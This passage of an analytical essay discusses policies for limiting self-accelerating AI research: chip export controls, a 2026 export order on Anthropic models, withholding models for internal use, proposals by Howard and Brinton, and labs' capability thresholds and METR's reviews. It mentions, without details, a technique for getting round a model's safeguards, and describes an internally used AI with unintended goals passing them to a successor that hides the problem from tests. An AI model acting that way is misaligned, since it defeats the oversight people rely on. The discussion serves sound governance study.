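The controls have changed repeatedly. Nvidia first designed slightly weaker chips for China to stay within the limits, and the US government restricted those too in October 2023. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip well above the previous limits, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese companies have also used chips they bought before the rules tightened, rented computing power in other countries, and obtained smuggled chips. The controls have also given China a strong reason to develop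 its own chip industry.

In the two-lab model, having fewer chips lowers the follower's own speed, f, and the number of AI agents it can run. Restricting chips is the only barrier discussed here that has these effects on a rival that copies nothing and uses nobody else's AI model.

Chip controls are more likely to speed up research at American labs than to slow it. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and demand exceeds supply, so when Nvidia can't sell a chip in China, an American lab or cloud company may be able to buy it. Nvidia loses some revenue that could have funded research on better chips, which might slow everyone later, but strong demand elsewhere reduces that loss. Anthropic has advised policymakers on export controls for years. A lab that supports such controls favors limiting foreign competitors in a way that may leave more chips for itself.

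### The June export order

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls restricting foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. The controls lasted until June 30. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a technique for getting around Fable's safeguards had prompted the order. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

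Customers who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights, so the order restricted foreigners' access to the model's answers, much as earlier controls had restricted their access to chips. The order was also far more abrupt than a contract or a classifier. For 18 days, foreign competitors could not use Fable for any work, including the ordinary programming that Anthropic's own safeguard allowed.

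The order could have affected Anthropic's research through both computing capacity and staff. The company lost revenue that could have paid for chips, but it could also use some of the capacity that had been serving customers for its own experiments. The effect on staff was potentially more direct, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A broad order on foreign access could therefore bar some of a lab's own researchers from using its best model. That would slow the lab, but how much would depend on its employees' nationalities rather than on how risky their work was.

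## Keeping a model from the public while using it inside

A lab can keep a model from all outsiders, foreign or domestic, by not releasing it. The lab gives up sales, but its researchers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. Withholding the model therefore looks like restraint but may not slow the lab's own work at all.

### Mythos Preview and Model 2

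Anthropic's staff got a first version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from that summer that criticises such delays. The model could find many severe software flaws, and in April the company offered it only to selected customers. Staff were exempt from the restriction, and Anthropic reported in a risk document on the model that it was heavily used internally for coding, generating data and other agent work. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on June 9, which gave Anthropic's researchers a 15-week head start.

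Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which it disclosed on August 14 in a 186-page risk report. Staff were using the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as describing the model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", with a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

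Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). This is plausible, and the modest improvement suggests that Anthropic was not hiding a breakthrough. But a lab's reason for withholding a model doesn't affect how fast it develops AI. Anthropic's staff had the stronger model and used it, and Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

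Safety policies have traditionally focused on release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash-testing cars. That approach makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, but a model that does AI research can cause harm before release. This was a practical concern by 2026, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law that required approval only before release would not cover an unreleased model like Model 2.

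### Measuring the release gap

The release gap is the difference in capability between the best model a lab uses internally and the best it offers the public. Measuring it requires scores for both on the same scale. Anthropic has such a scale, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A statistical method called item response theory estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It has little overlap with Epoch's public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

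METR published a chart of these scores in November that included several unreleased models, each dated from when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to compare the best internal and public models on each day from late February to late September, and found an average gap of about 5 points. Brinton also gives a gap of 5.4 points, which allows for the weeks when Fable was unavailable, and a gap of 4.5 points using another way of counting.

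To turn points into months, we need to know how fast the scores rise. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. On that trend, the gap is

5 / 29 = 0.17 years, or about two months.

This is a rough figure. Anthropic estimated that its models gained only about 15.5 points a year before late 2025. At that rate, 5 points would take almost four months. METR's estimates of the new pace, which Lorica gives as 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, would put the gap between about six weeks and three and a half months.

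The lead also varies a lot around the average. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 appear on the chart at the same dates as public models and lead them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, which dprkay converts to three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks the models in each pair are versions of the same pretrained model. If so, much of Brinton's average comes from the spring, when staff had Mythos Preview and the public did not. dprkay also notes that the scores have large error bars.

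If AI progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap. A 15-week delay would have meant a gap of 4.5 points at the old rate, but at 29 points a year it means 8.4 points. A lab could therefore keep its release schedule unchanged and still move further ahead of what the public can use.

Even a perfect score would not capture the whole difference between a lab and its customers. The chart leaves out any model that only a small team can use. Labs also run their models with far more computing power than customers do, according to the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Withholding models also makes the pace of progress harder to see from outside. Adding the internal models to the public ones raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. It also makes it much harder to believe that Mythos was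 a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which Mowshowitz says one could argue from the public models alone.

### Why a lab might gain by releasing less

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that labs will have growing reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. Its argument starts with AI researchers, who are a lab's scarcest and most expensive workers. If a model can do their job, the lab could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. It might then gain far more from using the model internally than from selling access to it.

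The paper's other reason is competition. If the first lab to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, selling a powerful model early gives rivals a tool for catching up. A lab might then stop releasing its best systems, and stop publishing what it knows about them, until it has a system that no rival can match.

The two-lab model shows why this incentive grows as AI gets better at research. With the original values, the follower gets half of the leader's AI help, and the gap between the labs settles at 0.4 + 1.2a, where a is the proportion AI adds to the leader's speed. If the leader withholds its models completely, the gap settles at 0.4 + 2a. Withholding adds 0.8a to the lead, which is very little while AI barely helps with research, but at a = 1 it widens the gap from 1.6 to 2.4.

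Stix and colleagues acknowledge having only thin evidence that labs had already begun to keep models from the public while using them internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Labs can have other reasons for such delays, including safety tests. OpenAI held back its Voice Engine for over a year, partly for safety research, which Stix and colleagues commend.

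So far, labs have not moved steadily towards secrecy. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026, and its 15-week head start with Mythos Preview was shorter than OpenAI's with GPT-4. The paper also supports its winner-takes-all argument with the fact that training a model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap. In an ordinary market, those costs are a reason to sell to as many customers as possible. The argument for withholding a model depends on AI research becoming more valuable than those sales, which may happen but had not happened at Anthropic by late 2026.

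### The cost in revenue and feedback

Withholding a model could slow a lab indirectly, because sales help pay for chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At tenfold growth, a two-month delay in all of a company's sales would reduce its revenue at any given time by about a third.

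Withholding a new model from the public while using it internally is close to the worst case for limiting self-accelerating development, because in the short run it could easily speed the lab up. The chips that would have served the new model's customers can go to research immediately, while lost revenue reduces the supply of chips only later. The lab also still sells its older models and can pay for chips with investors' money.

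The cost of withholding a model also depends on the competition. Customers will leave if a rival sells something better, but a lab far ahead of its rivals can keep its best model internal and still have the best product on the market with its second-best. The lab whose private lead is most worrying therefore loses the least revenue by withholding.

Losing feedback from the public probably harms safety more than it slows AI research. A released model usually goes through more testing, and its many users find faults that the lab missed. Stix and colleagues warn that an internal model may get less scrutiny and weaker safeguards, since safeguards often make a model less capable. But a lab's own staff are expert users for AI research, and they can quickly report whether the model writes good training code. Without outside users, the lab would learn much less about how the model behaves in a hospital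 or a bank.

### Barring the top lab from its own best model

Several proposals would tie a lab's internal use of a model to what others can use. Jeremy Howard's proposal would let everyone except the lab that made the top-ranked model use it for frontier research. Howard wrote in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power.

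In the two-lab model, the frontier does advance. Suppose the leader gives up all AI help and the follower gets all of it. The leader's people still move at 1, half the original speed of 2. The follower moves at 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 1.6 before copying, so it gains at least 0.6 a year, and more while there is something to copy. Starting 1.6 behind, it catches up after

T = (1/0.5) × ln(1 + 0.5 × 1.6/0.6) ≈ 1.7 years.

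From then on the labs take turns in the lead and advance at the average of about 1.33 a year mentioned earlier. The stronger lab leads two thirds of the time, advancing at 1 a year when ahead and 2 when behind, so its average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.33. The frontier moves faster after the follower catches up than it did before.

The claim would be true only if people could not improve AI without the top model and nobody who used that model could build a better one. Howard's rule gives the second lab the tool it needs to build a better model. The rule does much better at Howard's other aim, because neither lab can pull far ahead.

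How much the rule slows the leader also depends on which models "it" covers. Taken literally, the rule bars the leader from using its top model but not the one before. If the older model gives four fifths as much help, the leader slows by only a tenth, to 1.8, the gap settles at 0.4, and the follower never catches up. An effective rule would have to cover every model that offers substantial help with AI research.

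Ranking only public models would create another loophole, because a lab could avoid first place by keeping its best model secret. Howard's rule would then reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent, so someone would have to test internal models as well.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for internal research and development. This would let the public see how capable AI has become and, in Brinton's view, make the race somewhat less intense. Brinton concedes that it would not be enough by itself to control the pace of AI development.

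The two-lab model supports that concession. If the leader releases each AI model as soon as it is ready, the leader's speed stays at 2. The follower gets all of the leader's AI help, so its speed before copying is 1.6 and the gap halves to 0.8.

The rule slows the leader only if a release takes time. On the assumptions that gave a 1% loss for a three-week review, a nine-week wait, about the average gap, would slow the lab by about 3%. The effect is much larger if the lab decides that a model is too dangerous to release, because that decision, which used to affect only customers, would also stop the lab's own researchers from using the model at all.

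*Beware delaying public deployment* reaches a similar rule out of concern about losing control of AI. It considers a lab that uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor, then later releases the successor. If the first AI has goals its makers did not intend, it can pass them on while it does the research. By the time the lab tests the successor for release, the successor may be able to hide the problem, so delaying only the release comes too late. The essay recommends against such delays unless the lab also slows development and internal use, and suggests in a footnote that models nearly able to automate AI research should be public before they do any.

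One counterargument is that internal use helps a lab find out whether a model is safe. The essay gives this some weight but favors trying a new model first on work with lower stakes than AI research. Brinton's rule would in any case need an exception for testing, since a lab can't responsibly release a model that its staff have never run.

The rule would also need to define "the same model". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but only Fable has the safeguard against frontier AI development. If releasing Fable entitled Anthropic's researchers to use Mythos, the rule would barely restrict them. If they had to use Fable, Anthropic's own classifier would block some of their most important requests. That would slow the lab considerably and give it a strong reason to remove the safeguard.

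### Serving internal models to rival labs

A proposal called internal model transparency would require a lab to offer any model it uses internally to researchers at other labs. This is meant to reduce the incentive to build such models. Suppose Anthropic is ahead in coding and Google DeepMind in science. Anthropic could use its coding model to build a better science model than DeepMind's. If DeepMind's researchers had the same coding model, Anthropic would gain much less by building it, and both labs might put their money into something else.

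Under Brinton's rule, the two-lab model at first gives the same result as it does for prompt release. The leader stays at 2, the follower speeds up, and the gap settles at 0.8. Total progress rises for a while because the follower is catching up, a drawback that supporters of the proposal accept. Serving rivals would use some of the leader's chips, which might slow the leader slightly.

The proposal could matter by weakening the leader's incentive to automate AI research. At the moment, each unit of a adds 1.2 to the leader's eventual lead. If the follower gets all the AI help, the gap is 0.4 + 0.4a, so each unit adds only 0.4 and the competitive reward for automation falls by two thirds. Some reward remains because the leader in this example has better people to make use of the help. If the leader responded by investing less and a fell to 0.5, its speed would fall to 1.5. The same incentive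 would apply under Brinton's rule, since rivals can use a public model too.

Labs probably would not invest less, because a model that writes excellent code also earns a great deal of money from ordinary customers. Labs could also weaken the rule by serving rivals a worse version of the model or charging them prohibitive prices. A regulator would need to compare the two versions and decide which companies count as labs.

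| Rule in the two-lab model | Leader's speed | Follower's speed before copying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Leader withholds its models completely | 2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Howard's rule, covering all AI help | 1, then 1.33 on average | 1.6, then 1.33 on average | Close to 0 |
| Howard's rule, with the older model allowed | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Brinton's rule, with prompt release | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
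| Internal model transparency, investment unchanged | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Internal model transparency, a falls to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

### Misuse, distillation and foreign rivals

The obvious objection to wider access is that criminals and terrorists could use the model too. The objection is most serious for Brinton's and Howard's rules, which would give everyone else access. Internal model transparency would give access only to other labs, and perhaps to trusted outside evaluators, so it exposes the model to far fewer people. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but argues that early release lets more defenders prepare and that society can absorb a series of small improvements more easily than a sudden large one. The essay also judges the catastrophic risk from Mythos-level models to be quite low.

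That reply is more convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders can fix the flaws a model finds, than for biology, where developing a defence may take years. The essay notes this difference but adds that refusals can block dangerous biology requests without hurting defenders much. Labs have still been cautious about cyber risk. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

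Wider access also helps rivals, who can use the model for their own research or distill it. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, because it speeds up the field and shrinks the leader's lead. It suggests a safeguard against frontier AI research, like the one in Fable 5. A lab could combine this safeguard with public release, but not with Howard's rule or internal model transparency, which are both meant to help rivals with such research. Those proposals could still forbid rivals to train on the model's answers, although the labs' experience with distillation suggests that such a ban would be hard to enforce.

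A government that acts alone has more to lose when it faces foreign competition. Brinton thinks the United States could keep its lead over China under the release rule. The two-lab model partly supports this: the leader stays ahead even when the follower gets all of the leader's AI help, but the lead is only half as large. The lead would shrink further if release also made copying easier. An American rule on internal model transparency could leave Chinese labs out, but they could then keep automating research without sharing anything, while American labs would give up part of their advantage over one another.

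Supporters of internal model transparency reply that the race is mainly between American labs, so a domestic rule would remove much of the competitive pressure. They also think China might join an international version, because countries that are behind gain most from access. They expect such a deal to be fairly easy to check, since each country would only have to confirm that its own researchers could use the models used inside the other's labs. But confirming that a lab shares its declared model does not show that it has no better one, a problem nuclear inspectors also had in Iraq.

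## Capability thresholds in the labs' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that names levels of ability in advance, called capability thresholds, and sets precautions for a model that reaches them. A lab can test its best model against these thresholds, even though outsiders may not know how capable the model is. Most of the thresholds concern weapons or hacking, but each lab also has thresholds for AI that does AI research. These are the most likely to limit internal acceleration, because that research happens inside the lab.

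### The three labs' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold based on how fast AI capabilities improve. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of improvement in AI capabilities that is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

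The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these levels may change.

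The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation threshold when it can do all the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
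|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | High: a strong assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or five times the 2024 pace | Substantially faster progress, or full automation of a research team |
| Main evidence | Trend in capability scores, staff surveys, research tasks | Tasks from OpenAI's own engineering, replication of published papers | Research-engineering tasks, with an alert level set below the threshold |
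| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |

Each company judges for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold. Outside evaluators can disagree in public, but they can't trigger the response.

The responses differ more than the thresholds do. The next table sorts them by the three kinds of measure defined earlier.

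| Response | Lab | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection of the weights against theft | OpenAI from the High level; Google DeepMind at both thresholds | Anti-proliferation safeguard |
| A reviewed argument that large-scale internal use is safe | Google DeepMind | Internal safety condition |
| A fuller published risk analysis | Anthropic | None of the three, but it helps outsiders check the others |
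| A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level | OpenAI | Internal safety condition that can stop the lab |
| A delay if Anthropic has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic | Internal safety condition that can stop the lab |

None of these is a pace limit, because a lab with its safeguards ready would lose no time. Some could still slow a lab a great deal if the safeguards proved hard to build. OpenAI's halt is the strongest as written, but OpenAI sets the standard for ending it. Its speed test has a much higher threshold than Anthropic's. In the two-lab model, OpenAI's threshold of five times the old pace means a = 4, whereas METR's estimate puts Anthropic at about 1.

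OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic has gone further in making its promises depend on what its competitors do.

### Anthropic gives up halting alone

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, had two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need security strong enough to stop most criminal groups, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which Anthropic would need at least the next level of security,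 meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

If Anthropic couldn't meet a requirement, it had to reduce the risk by other means, withdrawing the model if necessary, and hold off training more capable ones. It had to do this even if no other company did. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Readers still generally took the policy as a promise to stop.

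Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, replaced this arrangement. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the old requirements are now recommendations. Anthropic itself must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its goals, and regular Risk Reports. An appendix on competitors sets out when the company would still delay:

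| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead, and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer has the lead |
| The competitors that matter have strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if that is what it takes |
| A close race with a less careful competitor | No commitment to delay |

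Like Davidson's speed limit, the commitment to delay lapses in a close race with a less careful rival. Anthropic itself judges the size of the lead in the first row, and outsiders can hardly check that judgement while labs keep their best models private.

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if it stopped on its own, less careful developers would set the pace. It also said that model testing had not produced the clear thresholds the older versions relied on, that governments had turned from safety rules to competitiveness, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without outside help. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new version, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

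Critics object to how the change was made as well as to its substance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he treats the matter as a question of trust. Anthropic's employees, policymakers and other labs had all made plans expecting the company to stop at a certain point. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic wrote the first version, so the company could have written then that it would stop only if others did, if that was what it meant.

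*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, is more favourable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, and it welcomes the Risk Reports and the roadmap, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

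I think the critics are right about the cost and GovAI is right about the alternative.

 

GovAI's defence assumes that Anthropic would not have kept the old promise. That assumption went untested because Anthropic dropped the promise before it judged that any model had reached the upper threshold.

In June, Anthropic still expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware responded that this is "obviously not going to happen". Amodei's later plan for coordinated limits is an attempt to bring about such a joint slowdown.

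### What counts as a doubling

Applying the doubling test requires separating the speed of progress from its cause. Anthropic's April 2026 scores for its own models illustrate the difficulty. Capability rose by 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by 28.8 points a year afterward, a ratio of 1.86. Placing the break in the trend one model later, at Opus 4.6, raises the later rate to 67.4 points a year and the ratio to 4.28. The higher ratio depends heavily on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview.

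Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it was well short of the threshold, because it attributed the jump to people. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes the company's explanation that the researchers involved had confirmed in interviews that they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Readers therefore had to trust the company about the cause of the jump, although they could check how fast progress had been.

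Under the attribution condition, a lab whose progress doubles because it buys far more chips doesn't meet the threshold, even though people outside the lab have just as little time to prepare. That makes sense for a test meant to detect self-acceleration, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of whether AI development as a whole is going too fast.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

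In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what it might mean for research, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the code. A standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, then gives

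researcher output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5 = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

An eightfold increase in code makes each researcher about 2.8 times as productive, because the extra code is worth less when thinking, planning and discussion do not increase with it.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa borrows an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

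With computing power held constant, an eightfold rise in code, which corresponds to 2.8 times the researcher output, would speed up research by about 80% (2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8). Doubling the pace would require 3.5 times the researcher output and, on the same assumptions, about 12 times as much code.

Applying Amdahl's law to the same case means assuming that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because researchers would spend all their time on the other half of the job and have no use for more code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code isn't very useful.

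Kwa's figure of 2.8 hardly changes with how easily code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, an eightfold rise implies that coding became about 23 times faster and researchers spent the time they saved on thinking, which raises their output by a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, coding became only about four times faster, but researchers now do almost nothing else, and their output rises by a factor of 3.07.

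The quality of the code matters much more:

| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Researcher output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| All code is equally useful | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Needed for a doubling of the pace | 3.5 times | 2 times |

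The estimate of how much longer code gets when developers can use AI comes from an early-2025 METR trial and is very uncertain. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before, or write code because it has become fun. One commenter on Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. But AI probably helps with more than code, and if it made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, researcher output would rise 3.2 times. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

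Cotra, who also works at METR, thinks a doubling takes much more than this, because capabilities depend on the size of training runs as well as on research. If better algorithms used to supply half of the growth in capabilities and larger training runs the other half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

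Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic would need a speedup of about ten times by November 2026, close to the twelve times that its staff informally reported.

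Under these estimates, a company's daily work can change enormously while its overall progress stays below the threshold. The threshold may also trigger late. Kwa calculates that a lab with Greenblatt's exponents would reach it only after automating more than 90% of its coding. If the lab's computing power had grown eightfold by then, its research would already be moving about five times as fast as before.

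### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3, published in February 2026, rated the danger from automated research as very low and concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show differences between strong models, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

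METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this evidence did not support the conclusion. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model fell short.

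The survey's wording also nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Its introduction described it as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and its central table covered abilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. Five people at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they had meant. Four then agreed that the model fell short, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR found that Anthropic still reported that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct this.

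METR doubted the method as well as the wording. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. People who misjudge their own speed by that much are unlikely to accurately predict what a model could do after three months of improvements.

A more basic objection was that Anthropic had only ruled out full automation of research, when progress could speed up enormously without it. For example, AI could run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. The doubling test handles this case better because it doesn't require AI to replace anybody.

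METR nonetheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use comes only after release, so it can't help a lab decide whether to use a new model internally. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but the review was published without redactions.

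### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

Later models were much better at research, and Anthropic's statements became less confident:

| 2026 | Anthropic's finding |
|---|---|
| February, Risk Report | Opus 4.6 is far from full automation; risk very low |
| April, Mythos Preview system card | Well short of a sustained doubling due to AI |
| June, Mythos 5 system card | Threshold not met; the model is not close to replacing research staff |
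| August, Risk Report | Research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| September 1, Mythos 5.1 system card | Threshold not met; risk low; acceleration in line with current trends |
| Late September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast |

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on two findings. The model was still well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers, and it sped up internal research about as much as expected from existing trends. Outside tests by METR were consistent with this.

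The second finding is weaker than it sounds because the threshold compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much, while the "current trend" already includes months of AI assistance. If that trend is already close to double the earlier pace, a model can be exactly on trend and still take the company over the threshold.

The comparison with staff has a similar weakness, because a model can have worse judgement than a good researcher and still save that researcher most of the working week. A task score such as Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup of training code also doesn't show how much faster research as a whole has become.

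Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate, which means they were becoming too easy to show differences between strong models. METR has had the same difficulty with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

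Harder tasks partly solve this problem. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Such tasks measure what a model can do alone, so a lab has to study its own operations to find out how much the model speeds them up.

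### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the analysis between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

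METR publicly estimated that Anthropic's scores on the capability index the company itself uses had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic would make almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

The statistical interval covers only part of the uncertainty, since other analyses gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Its estimate was lower, at 1.4, when it included all developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also consists mostly of well-specified tasks, on which progress may be faster than on open-ended work.

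According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The reasons for this guess are redacted, so outsiders can examine the speed estimate but not the attribution to AI.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the evidence it could not discuss had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The full report therefore may not settle the question of risk.

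### Did METR contradict the company?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report was much less definite than the public one. The private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

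The two organisations' numbers barely differ, and an estimate just below two is well within METR's interval. They disagreed about what to tell the public. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A threshold encourages this problem, because a company with an estimate of 1.97 and a large margin of error can truthfully say it is below two, and readers may conclude that it is comfortably below.

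METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it objected that the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold, which is supposed to trigger precautions before the risk becomes high.

Whether they had crossed it depends partly on how one reads the attribution condition. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to

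1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times.

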